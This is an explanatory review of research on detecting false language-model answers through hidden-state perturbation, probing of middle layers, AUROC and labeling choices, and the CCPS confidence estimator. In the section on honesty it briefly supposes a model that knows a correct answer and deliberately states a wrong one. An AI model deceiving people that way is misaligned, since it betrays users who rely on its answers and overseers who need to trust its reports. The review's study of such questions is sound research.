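# Stability of hidden-layer representations under perturbation and the truthfulness of language model answers

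## Hidden states, perturbations and how truthfulness is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answer to a factual question can be wrong or unsupported yet as fluent as a correct one, which researchers call a hallucination. The wording rarely reveals the error, so many researchers study the vectors of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Some of them perturb those vectors, or the text that produces them, and measure how much changes. The practical aim is a detector that flags probable errors without looking anything up. The underlying question is whether stability inside the network is related to truth at all.

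### From question to answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same design. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds an update to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the state after layer 20 is the state after layer 10 plus the ten updates in between.

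After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, the temperature setting controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one.

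*Shaking to Reveal* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA: who was the next British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour? The correct answer, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, spans several tokens, each with its own hidden state at every layer, so researchers must choose which tokens and which layer to study. *Shaking to Reveal* uses the hidden state of the text's final token at an intermediate layer. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) uses every token of the answer, but only at the last layer. A change to a last-layer state reaches the logits almost directly, whereas a change at an intermediate layer must first pass through the remaining layers, which can shrink or magnify it.

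### Truth, confidence, honesty and consistency

Suppose the model answers "Herbert Asquith", who became Prime Minister only in 1908, after Campbell-Bannerman. The answer is false regardless of the model's internal states. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) specifies in a footnote that "true" and "false" describe a statement's relation to the world, not whether it agrees with some hidden belief. In this sense, a truthful answer is one that agrees with the facts or, in practice, with the reference answer in a dataset, whatever the intent behind it.

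Confidence is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. One method of measuring it, known as P(True), asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and takes the probability of the token for "true". A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Because calibration is measured over the whole set of answers, a well-calibrated model can still give a wrong answer a confidence of 0.9.

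*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with ground truth. A model that gives the wrong name for a prime minister is honest but mistaken if it learned that name as the correct one. If it knows the right name and deliberately gives the wrong one, it is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate. Both definitions of honesty require some way to establish what a model believes, and *Truthful AI* called it unclear whether systems of its day, such as GPT-3, had beliefs at all. The hallucination detectors avoid this problem because they compare answers with references instead of measuring belief. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) uses "honest" more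 narrowly, for a recommendation to tell the truth in a moral dilemma. Such a recommendation is not true or false in the way that a prime minister's name is, so findings about its stability apply to factual answers only by analogy.

Consistency means that a model gives the same answer each time it is sampled. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tests this strictly by generating one greedy answer and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5, then checking whether all 16 mean the same thing. If they do and the answer is wrong, the paper classes it as a self-consistent error. Answer stability means that the model keeps its answer under a perturbation. This is a harder test than resampling, which changes neither the question nor the model, but a firmly learned mistake could still pass it.

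### Ways to disturb a model

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input text, its embeddings or a hidden state. The simplest kind adds text. Sample-Specific Prompting (SSP), the detector of Luo and colleagues, follows the answer with a short stylistic sentence that changes the tone but not the facts. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden states of the question and answer do not change. The new sentence can affect only the tokens that come after it, so its effect has to be measured at the end of the text.

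Other researchers reword the input. *Think Before You Lie* paraphrases its dilemmas. Haller and colleagues alter true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They also negate the statements, which reverses their truth value, so the labels must change too. The other edits are supposed to preserve the meaning, though enough typos can presumably destroy it.

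In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) test how single keywords affect a model's answer. One of their prompts asks for a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with an act named the All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as options. The model chooses Clapton, although the second condition rules him out. To find out which words drive such a choice, they replace the embeddings of one keyword with the model's average embedding and leave the other tokens unchanged. As a control, they do the same to a nearby span of equal length that contains no keyword. They then measure how much the difference in log-likelihood per token between the two options changes. The average size of the change was 0.453 across 454 wrong answers and 0.500 across 612 correct ones, so a strong reaction to a missing keyword does not mark an error. Their detector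 also uses the model's preference after the keyword is removed. The model often switches from a wrong answer to the right one, whereas if its original answer was correct, it tends to become undecided.

Random noise can perturb hidden states without anyone having to choose which words to change. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to hidden states, and also substitute words and make other edits to the text. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to the activations of some layers and then samples answers from the perturbed model. The idea is that ordinary sampling reflects uncertainty in the data, while the noise represents uncertainty about the model's parameters, which are learned from a finite training set.

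The choice of where to add noise, or which words to measure, can determine the result. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) perturbs embeddings to detect persistent errors and measures only the entities in an answer, such as names. This restriction made little difference on TriviaQA, where answers are short. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, where the model writes complete sentences, performance collapsed without it because filler words obscured the signal.

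The most targeted perturbation is the one Khanmohammadi and colleagues use in their confidence estimator, CCPS. For each token of the answer, they use the gradient to find the direction of change in the last hidden state that lowers the token's probability fastest. They then shift the state in that direction in five steps, up to a length of 20. By contrast, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for these models, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. An answer that survives a random push may therefore change under a targeted push of the same length.

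### What researchers measure afterwards

Displacement is how far a hidden state moves under a perturbation. The usual measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the states before and after, where cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, suppose a state with two numbers moves from (3,4) to (4,3). The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the displacement is 0.04. The measure captures only changes in direction, so a move from (3,4) to (6,8) has zero displacement even though the two points are a distance of 5 apart.

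Studies use displacement differently. Luo and colleagues treat it as the response to a perturbation, measured after a small trained network has re-encoded both states. Luan and colleagues also compute 1 minus the cosine, but they use it to measure the strength of the perturbation. The response they measure is the fall in a classifier's confidence.

Simpler measures look only at the output. *Think Before You Lie* counts flips, cases where the recommendation changes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues record, among many other features, how large the perturbation must be before a different token ranks first. An answer can count as stable on these measures even if its hidden state has moved a good deal, because they depend only on the final ranking of the tokens.

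Haller and colleagues test whether a model's hidden states still separate true statements from false ones after the statements are perturbed, which is a property of a set of statements rather than of a single answer. They do this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. A probe can be linear, which amounts to logistic regression, or a small network such as SAPLMA, an established design with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Haller and colleagues train new probes on the perturbed statements instead of reusing old ones. If a new probe also fails, the cause is probably the hidden states rather than the probe's lack of training on similar data, although a different kind of probe might have found the distinction.

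A probe on the unperturbed hidden state is also the natural baseline for other methods, because it needs only one pass through the model. A method that perturbs the state and runs the model again, sometimes many times, has to outperform the probe to justify the extra computation.

### AUROC

Most of these studies report how well a score separates truthful answers from false ones by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random truthful answer above a random false one, so it can be found by counting pairs. If a detector gives two truthful answers scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and two false answers scores of 0.25 and 0.10, the truthful answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.20 and 0.25. The AUROC is therefore 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

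A score with no information gets an AUROC of 0.5. If the detector is reversed, so that a low score counts as the sign of truth, the same four answers give one correct pair out of four, or 0.25. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore means that the signal runs the other way, and flipping the sign gives a working detector. In a dispute about whether true answers move more or less than false ones, the main thing to know is whether the AUROC of raw displacement is above or below 0.5. A detector trained on labelled answers no longer shows this, because training gives truthful answers high scores whether they move more or less.

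AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect bad calibration. Luan and colleagues instead report the area under the precision-recall curve. On this metric, an uninformative score gets roughly the share of positive cases in the test set, which varies between datasets, and their numbers are not directly comparable with AUROC values from other papers.

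### Where the labels come from

Computing an AUROC requires answers that are already labeled true or false. Multiple-choice answers are easy to label, because the chosen letter can be checked against the correct one. Free-text answers need a reference answer and a rule for deciding what counts as a match. For example, the rule should accept both "Campbell-Bannerman" and "Sir Henry, the Liberal leader" as naming the same person.

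Checking an answer's word overlap with a reference answer takes little compute. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and a common convention accepts an answer that scores above 0.3. This rule can reject a correct answer that is worded differently and accept a wrong one that differs from the reference only by a name. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human graders on 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from the NQ-Open dataset. ROUGE accepted many hallucinations, and a language model used as a judge agreed with the humans much more closely. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the two methods disagreed, so it allows a fair comparison between them but doesn't show how often either is wrong on ordinary data.

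Other automatic rules also have faults. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also checked a strict test of natural language inference, which accepts an answer only if one text logically entails the other. ROUGE-L leaned towards false negatives, while the entailment test produced almost nothing but false positives (98.3 to 99.4%). The cut-off that agreed best with human labels was 0.01, which makes the test barely strict at all, and even then agreement was modest. Among the models used as judges, the smaller ones that researchers can run locally were more erratic than the larger hosted ones.

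Luo and colleagues have the model DeepSeek-V3 score each answer from 0 to 1 for similarity in meaning to the reference, and count answers above 0.5 as truthful. They repeat the comparison with ROUGE-L and with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to grade open-ended answers. They justify this with a comparison by Kapoor and colleagues that predates GPT-4o-mini. In it, GPT-4's estimates of accuracy differed from those of human graders by 4.5% on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 8.7%.

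Refusals to answer are harder to label than paraphrases. The judge in *CHORD* (2026) sorts answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, and the protocol then merges abstentions with correct answers. This fits the definition in *Truthful AI*, since the reply "I don't know" contains no falsehood. A rule based on similarity to the reference answer would tend to label the same reply a hallucination.

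Such choices can change a result substantially. In the example with four answers, suppose that the false answer with the score 0.25 was actually correct and that ROUGE-L rejected it for its wording. Correcting the label gives three truthful answers, at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and one false answer, at 0.10. The AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1 without any change to the detector.

### Three views of stability

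Khanmohammadi and colleagues hold that it takes a larger perturbation to shift the hidden states behind correct answers. Luan and colleagues similarly place factual knowledge in stable regions and hallucinations at the unstable edges of those regions. Luo and colleagues expect the opposite in the middle layers, where a truthful answer is closely tied to its input, so its hidden state shifts more under perturbation than that of a hallucination. Haller and colleagues find that true and false statements become less separated as their wording grows less like the training text, even for questions the model answers correctly. This suggests that representations are more stable when the wording is familiar to the model.

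## Whether middle layers carry more meaning than the output

Luo and colleagues measure displacement at an intermediate layer because they expect that layer to reflect an answer's meaning better than the output does. Designers of other detectors share this belief, which covers three claims that need different evidence. Middle layers may be more abstract, representing what a text is about and dropping details of its wording. They may contain information that the output lacks. Or they may contain the same information in a form that is easier to read, for example with a linear probe.

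Information can be present but hard to find, as in a telephone directory. The directory lists the owner of every number in town, but it is sorted by name, so finding the owner of a given number means going through the book entry by entry. An edition sorted by number would contain the same information and make the search easy.

Taken across all tokens, the middle layers contain at least as much information as the output, but no more than the embeddings. The layers involve no randomness, so the states of all tokens at layer 20 completely determine the states at layer 21 and eventually the logits. Anything that can be computed from layer 28 can therefore, in principle, be computed from layer 20, or from the embeddings, which still contain the whole text. The state of a single token, however, can gain information through attention. The embedding of a question mark contains no information about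 the question before it, but twenty layers later a probe on the same token may predict whether the model will answer correctly.

### The geometry of the middle layers

The older evidence for abstraction is geometric. Researchers treat the hidden states of many inputs at one layer as a cloud of points and estimate its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in the cloud with little loss of information. A thread coiled in a room occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number, the distance along the thread, locates any point on it.

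*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) estimates the intrinsic dimension d with TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of points is constant at that scale, the ratio μ of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds a value x with probability x^(−d). The maximum-likelihood estimate of d is 1 divided by the average of ln μ. An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and 0.05 gives 20. The average is smaller in higher dimensions because a point's nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance from it.

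Valeriani and colleagues studied ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and Image GPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel. In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, depending on model size. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch and rose again near the end. To find which layers captured meaning, they counted how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours shared an ancestor with it but had a dissimilar sequence. The score was about 0.8 in the low-dimensional stretch and only 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In Image GPT, neighbours shared an ImageNet label most often about 40% of the way through the network. They likened these networks to autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. In a preliminary check on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a language model, sentences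 with the same sentiment lay closest together at the first dip in dimension. However, the dimension profile had three peaks, and they could not yet explain its later part.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied the approach to five 32-layer language models, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three corpora and recorded the state of the final token. Each state has 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It peaked in a stretch that began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where the stretch ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension stayed low in all layers when the text was shuffled, and the peak in Pythia grew during training, so the peak depends on both coherent text and what the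 model has learned.

They compared layers using a measure called information imbalance. For each passage, they found the nearest neighbour at layer A and looked up that neighbour's rank at layer B, where rank 1 means still the nearest. The imbalance from A to B is the average rank multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of passages. Among 10,000 passages, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.01, so A predicts the neighbourhoods of B well. Random ranks average about 5,000 and give an imbalance of 1. The imbalance from each layer to the first was highest around the peak in dimension, where passages that were neighbours had mostly been far apart as embeddings.

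Probes' accuracy at recovering the length of a sentence began to fall sharply at the start of the peak or shortly before it, and their accuracy at detecting particular words also fell. Probes for disturbed word order, semantically odd words and implausibly ordered clauses were at or near their most accurate within the peak. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the peak as an abstraction phase. After it, accuracy at detecting words rose again, probably because the model was preparing to output one. Accuracy on syntax, meaning, sentiment and toxicity stayed roughly level.

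These results support a narrow version of the claim about abstraction. The middle layers hold less surface detail than the layers around them, but the later layers keep the abstract content and bring back information about words. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and average surprisal. That correlation comes from 15 data points from only five models.

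Valeriani and colleagues find the meaning in the dip after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues find it in the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues suspect a difference in method, since the earlier study averaged over tokens and relied on nearest neighbours, whereas they trained probes on the final token. A nearest-neighbour test succeeds only if a property dominates the distances between states. A probe needs just one direction along which the property shows, and in a high-dimensional cloud of states that direction may contribute little to the distances. If so, the meaning is present in both the peak and the dip, but a nearest-neighbour test detects it more easily in the dip.

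### How much better the middle layers do on ordinary tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether middle layers are more useful in practice by using each layer's output as an embedding on 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and reranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with an average improvement of 2% to 16%. The pattern held for decoder models such as Pythia and Llama 3, for BERT, which reads text in both directions, and for Mamba, which processes sequences without attention.

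Skean and colleagues describe the layers with an entropy computed from a matrix of dot products between token states. Dividing the matrix's eigenvalues by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It equals log 10 if the tokens spread evenly over ten directions and approaches zero if nearly all of them lie along one. Within a prompt, the entropy in Pythia dips in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as compression. This dip is compatible with the peak in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found using the final tokens of thousands of passages, because the tokens within each prompt can crowd together while the prompts spread out.

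Skean and colleagues also altered prompts with small edits, such as random character swaps, and measured how similar each layer's representations of the altered versions of a prompt remained. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, this stability was strongly associated with performance on the tasks. Their main statistic, distance correlation, has no sign, so it does not show by itself that the more stable layers did better. The test also compares layers rather than answers, and a layer that is stable overall can still represent true and false answers with equal stability.

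Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours the intermediate layers, because there are dozens of them and only one last layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, reduced this advantage by fixing the depth at 60%. They tested nine language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, using logistic regression probes. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth changed the average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, with a mean gain of about half a point. This may slightly overstate the gain, since they chose 60% after looking at the best depths in the same models.

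The choice of vector within the layer mattered more. When Odonnat and colleagues used the normalised state that the layer at the same depth passes to its feed-forward network, accuracy rose to between 2.0 and 3.5 points above the last-layer baseline. Normalisation only rescales a state, so it cannot have added information. One likely reason for the gain is that they average the states over all tokens before training the probe, and without normalisation a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate that average. How easily the information can be extracted may also explain why Skean and colleagues found larger gains, since clustering and reranking use distances between embeddings directly, with no trained classifier to pick out the useful directions.

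### What the logits keep

If a language model loses information before its output, it is unlikely to lose it in the last matrix multiplication. This step computes z = Wh, where h is the normalised last hidden state with d numbers, W is the output matrix, and z contains the logits for the V tokens of the vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, d is 4,096 and V is about 128,000, so the multiplication maps the state into a much larger space. If W has full column rank, meaning no column is a linear combination of the others, two different states cannot produce the same logits, and anyone who knows W can recover the state from the logits as h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz.

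In a model with states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, the rows of W might be (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The state (2,−1) then gives the logits 2, −1 and 1. The first two logits are the state itself, and the third is redundant because it always equals their sum.

Converting logits to probabilities loses little more information. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the log-probabilities in the example are 2−c, −1−c and 1−c for some unknown c. But the third logit must equal the sum of the other two, which determines c. The same method recovers the logits in a real model unless W can produce a vector of equal logits.

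Normalisation before the multiplication discards some information. Many current models divide the state by its root mean square, which removes only its length. An older variant also subtracts the mean. Cosine displacement ignores length, so anyone with all the logits of a root-mean-square model before and after a perturbation could compute the displacement of the last hidden state exactly, apart from rounding errors. A linear probe on all the logits could also match any linear probe on the normalised state, but it would be harder to train because it would have 128,000 inputs.

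The redundancy means that the model's logits can reach only a d-dimensional slice of a V-dimensional space, so the model cannot produce every possible probability distribution. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) traces this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, to Yang and colleagues (2017). It also cites a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that, for practical purposes, the bottleneck does not restrict the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Even where the bottleneck does restrict the model's output, it erases no information from h.

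Any loss of information must therefore happen in the layers before the last state or when someone keeps only part of the output. The second kind of loss can be very large, since a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits and a "yes" or "no" reply at most one.

### Hidden states and logits compared

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, a technique that shows what a middle layer would predict. It applies the model's final matrix to the middle layer's state, which gives the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose and colleagues (2023) refined it into the tuned lens, which first passes the state through a learned linear map with an offset. This makes the predictions from intermediate layers better calibrated.

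Fedzechkina and colleagues used the tuned lens to directly compare hidden states, intermediate predictions and final logits. They showed a vision-language model an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. The answer takes one bit, while the image contains a lot of information irrelevant to the question. They tested three models on 2,400 synthetic scenes with three to ten coloured shapes and on photographs from the MSCOCO dataset, adding noise or blur to some copies. They then trained probes to predict properties of the image from what the model had computed for the first token of its reply.

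The probes read either the hidden state, the "yes" and "no" logits at every layer as estimated by the tuned lens, or the highest final logits. The number of final logits ranged from 2 to 15 times L, where L is the number of layers (33 to 41 in these models). The following results are for linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B with the synthetic scenes. The colour and size columns show balanced accuracy, and the last column shows the average error in counting the other objects.

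| What the probe reads | Colour of the target object | Size of the target object | Number of other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Path of "yes" and "no" through the layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top L logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Top 2L logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
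| Top 15L logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A probe on the top 500 to 600 logits, a small part of the vocabulary, nearly matches one on the best hidden layer for the target, the object the question asks about. This holds even for properties the question never mentions, such as the size of a cylinder when the prompt asks only about a blue cylinder. The top logits preserve less information about the other objects. A probe on the path through the layers, which has exactly as many numbers as the top 2L logits, does somewhat better than a probe on those logits for the other objects and no better for the target.

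The two highest logits contain little information beyond the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that these two are enough to predict the level and type of noise with high accuracy, but the accuracies they report are lower. For the type of noise, accuracy on the synthetic scenes was 0.37 in Qwen3-VL-8B and about 0.5 in the other two models, against a baseline of 0.33. They also simulated a commercial interface that shows only the 20 highest logits for each query. With this limit, accuracy on colour in Qwen3-VL-8B fell to at most 0.48. In the photographs, a probe detected whether a person was present with an accuracy of 0.94 from the best hidden layer and 0.92 from the top 13L logits, but only 0.58 when 20 logits were visible.

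The hidden states in this comparison come from the best layer, which was usually an intermediate one, although the last layer was typically comparable. In these models, then, the middle layers contain little information about the image that the last layer lacks, and the severe losses come from discarding most of the logits. Information about whether an answer is true may follow a different pattern, because a model has to compute any sign of its own error, whereas the colour of a cylinder is already in the image. The last layers could in principle remove that sign. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not probe for correctness, but they warn that methods for detecting hallucinations from logits may pick up properties of the input unrelated to the answer. The same risk applies to probes on hidden states, which contain even more of these properties.

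### Where detectors of false answers work best

Evidence about truth itself comes from the detectors. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the hidden states of one layer whether the model's answer is correct. GPT-4o provides the labels by comparing each answer with a reference. The method does not perturb the states. Its main version is large for a probe, a transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters that reads the states of all the tokens. It can work from the question alone, before the model has written anything, or from the question and answer together, and it adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

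They trained a separate detector at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B on WebQuestions, a dataset of about 6,000 questions about people, places and other entities. AUROC rose with small fluctuations to 0.877 near layer 20, then gradually declined. It peaked near layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, where the curve was much more jagged. These peaks lie at about 71%, 44% and 80% of the depth. Luo and colleagues also get their best results with SSP in the middle layers. But the peaks in the three models span more than a third of the depth, so a layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another.

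The main comparison in *DRIFT* uses the best layer for each method, model and dataset, which probably makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. The paper's test of transfer between datasets avoids this by fixing layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B in advance. Detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another still had AUROC values mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. So the exact layer seems to matter less than the curves might suggest, at least within one model.

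It is less clear what the detector measures. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.940 with the question and answer and 0.873 with the question alone, so about 85% of its improvement over chance (0.5) was available without an answer. The middle layers may mostly reveal whether the question is a kind the model can answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their method detects uncertainty and cannot catch systematic errors that the model learned from incorrect training data.

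The paper suggests using the detector to pass risky questions to a stronger model. In its example on TriviaQA, dropping the 20% of questions with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%, and keeping only the top 40% raised it to 97.7%. However, the paper's table of labels lists the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, so these gains are hard to interpret. The paper also argues that the gap between middle layers and output grows with model size, because a summary measure of accuracy after rejecting doubtful answers improved from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But that measure rises whenever a model gets more answers right, so a real test would need to compare the middle and last layers at each size.

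Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute the decline after layer 20 to a projection towards token space, which they say discards signs of confidence not needed to predict the next token, but they do not test this. The final matrix cannot cause the decline, because it comes after the last hidden state and preserves nearly all of it, so any loss must occur in the last eight layers. Alternatively, the signal may remain intact but become harder for the detector to learn. In that case, more training data or a larger detector at the last layer should close the gap, whereas neither would help if the signal is gone.

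### Accumulated bias or specialisation in the next token

Luo and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of middle layers to bias that accumulates from layer to layer. This bias can make the output diverge from the underlying reasoning, which the middle layers reflect more faithfully. The alternative explanation is that late layers specialise in choosing the next token, and information that does not serve this purpose becomes harder to read or disappears.

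If specialisation explains the middle layers' advantage, they should also do better on properties unrelated to truth. Skean and colleagues found this for ordinary text tasks, and Valeriani and colleagues found it for the ancestry of proteins. Bias in a model's answers would not explain why the last layer of a protein model is worse at grouping distantly related proteins. The renewed rise in word detection that Cheng and colleagues observed also fits specialisation. Their probes for syntax and meaning stayed accurate to the last layer, so late layers do not seem to corrupt the meaning of the text in general.

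Changing the training task is a more direct way to test whether late layers specialise in it. Odonnat and colleagues probed a pretrained vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the data for the probing task. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers gave the best accuracy when those data differed greatly from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers, as one would expect if late layers specialise.

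Results from vision models are more mixed. Skean and colleagues found that the middle layers worked best in AIM, which predicts image patches in order, while four models with other training objectives improved steadily up to the last layer. They conclude that predicting the next item in a sequence causes the mid-layer peak. But the middle layers are also best in ESM-2, which learns by filling in gaps instead. Odonnat and colleagues also found that intermediate layers beat the last one on Quickdraw, a set of hand-drawn sketches that look little like natural images, even in DINOv3, which does not learn by predicting the next patch. The difference between the pretraining data and the task seems to matter as well as the training objective.

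Some evidence suggests that answers can get worse in late layers. When Fedzechkina and colleagues added heavy noise to photographs, the tuned lens often showed a high probability of "yes" in the middle layers and a lower one at the end. The late layers may be overriding a correct answer, or the middle layers may have a general leaning towards "yes", which would appear just as strongly for objects that are not in the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues also cite Halawi and colleagues (2024), who studied prompts with false demonstrations, as evidence that some layers can contain the true answer when the output is wrong. But the misleading examples in such prompts come from outside the model, while Luo and colleagues study the model's own bias. Haller and colleagues found that truth judgements based on the output deteriorate faster under rewording than those of probes, which is compatible with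 either explanation.

Specialisation is the better supported explanation for the general advantage of middle layers, although none of these experiments changed a language model's training task and then measured the truthfulness of its answers. The two explanations also overlap, because a preference for a famous name over the correct but obscure one is a bias that training on next-token prediction tends to reward. To isolate the role of bias, one could count how often a middle layer favours the right answer to a factual question when the output is wrong, and how often the late layers correct a middle layer's mistake.

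## The view that correct answers resist being pushed

A small disturbance should not change an answer that a model's training data strongly support, but it may change a guess, which has little support. This reasoning extends an older finding that a model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer across repeated samples. Sampling is slow because the model must write many answers, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues look for stability in the hidden states behind a single answer. They expect a push against a chosen token to change the output less when the model is confident in that token, and they test whether this stability predicts a correct answer.

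### How CCPS works

CCPS handles one token of the answer at a time and leaves the language model unchanged. It starts from the last hidden state h that produced the token and computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. CCPS then scales the gradient of this loss with respect to h to length 1, which gives the direction of the push, d, and computes five new states: h + 4d, h + 8d and so on up to h + 20d. Multiplying each state by the output matrix gives five new sets of logits without rerunning any of the model's layers.

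CCPS calculates 75 features for each token from these logits and states. Twelve are measured before any push, including the token's probability, the entropy of the model's predictions and the gap between the two highest logits. Three more are the length of the gradient, the size of the push needed to put a different token first, and the total drop in the token's log-probability over the five steps. The other 60 summarize 15 quantities, such as the entropy after the push and the divergence between the old and new predictions, by their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation across the five pushes.

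A small neural network then uses the features to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, it first compresses the 75 numbers to eight. This version has 9,542 trainable parameters. For open-ended answers of up to 30 tokens, the network uses convolutional layers, which combine the features of neighbouring tokens. It is first trained to separate correct from incorrect answers in the compressed space, and then the whole network is trained to predict correctness.

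Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained it on about 18,600 questions from existing datasets. They tested it on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. They mainly compared it with LitCab, which learns a correction to the logits, and Calibration-Tuning (CT), which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers.

### Results on four models

The study's main measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, the study sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.5, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1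 = 0.06, or 6%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that CCPS cut this error by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points on average, compared with the strongest prior method. The table gives AUROC in percent. Each cell shows the result for CCPS, followed by the better result from LitCab and CT.

| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
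| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 / 77.1 | 67.9 / 63.6 | 69.3 / 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 68.0 | 66.6 / 69.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 83.3 / 78.2 | 77.2 / 60.1 | 71.4 / 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8 / 67.2 | 77.8 / 70.3 | 66.4 / 62.3 |

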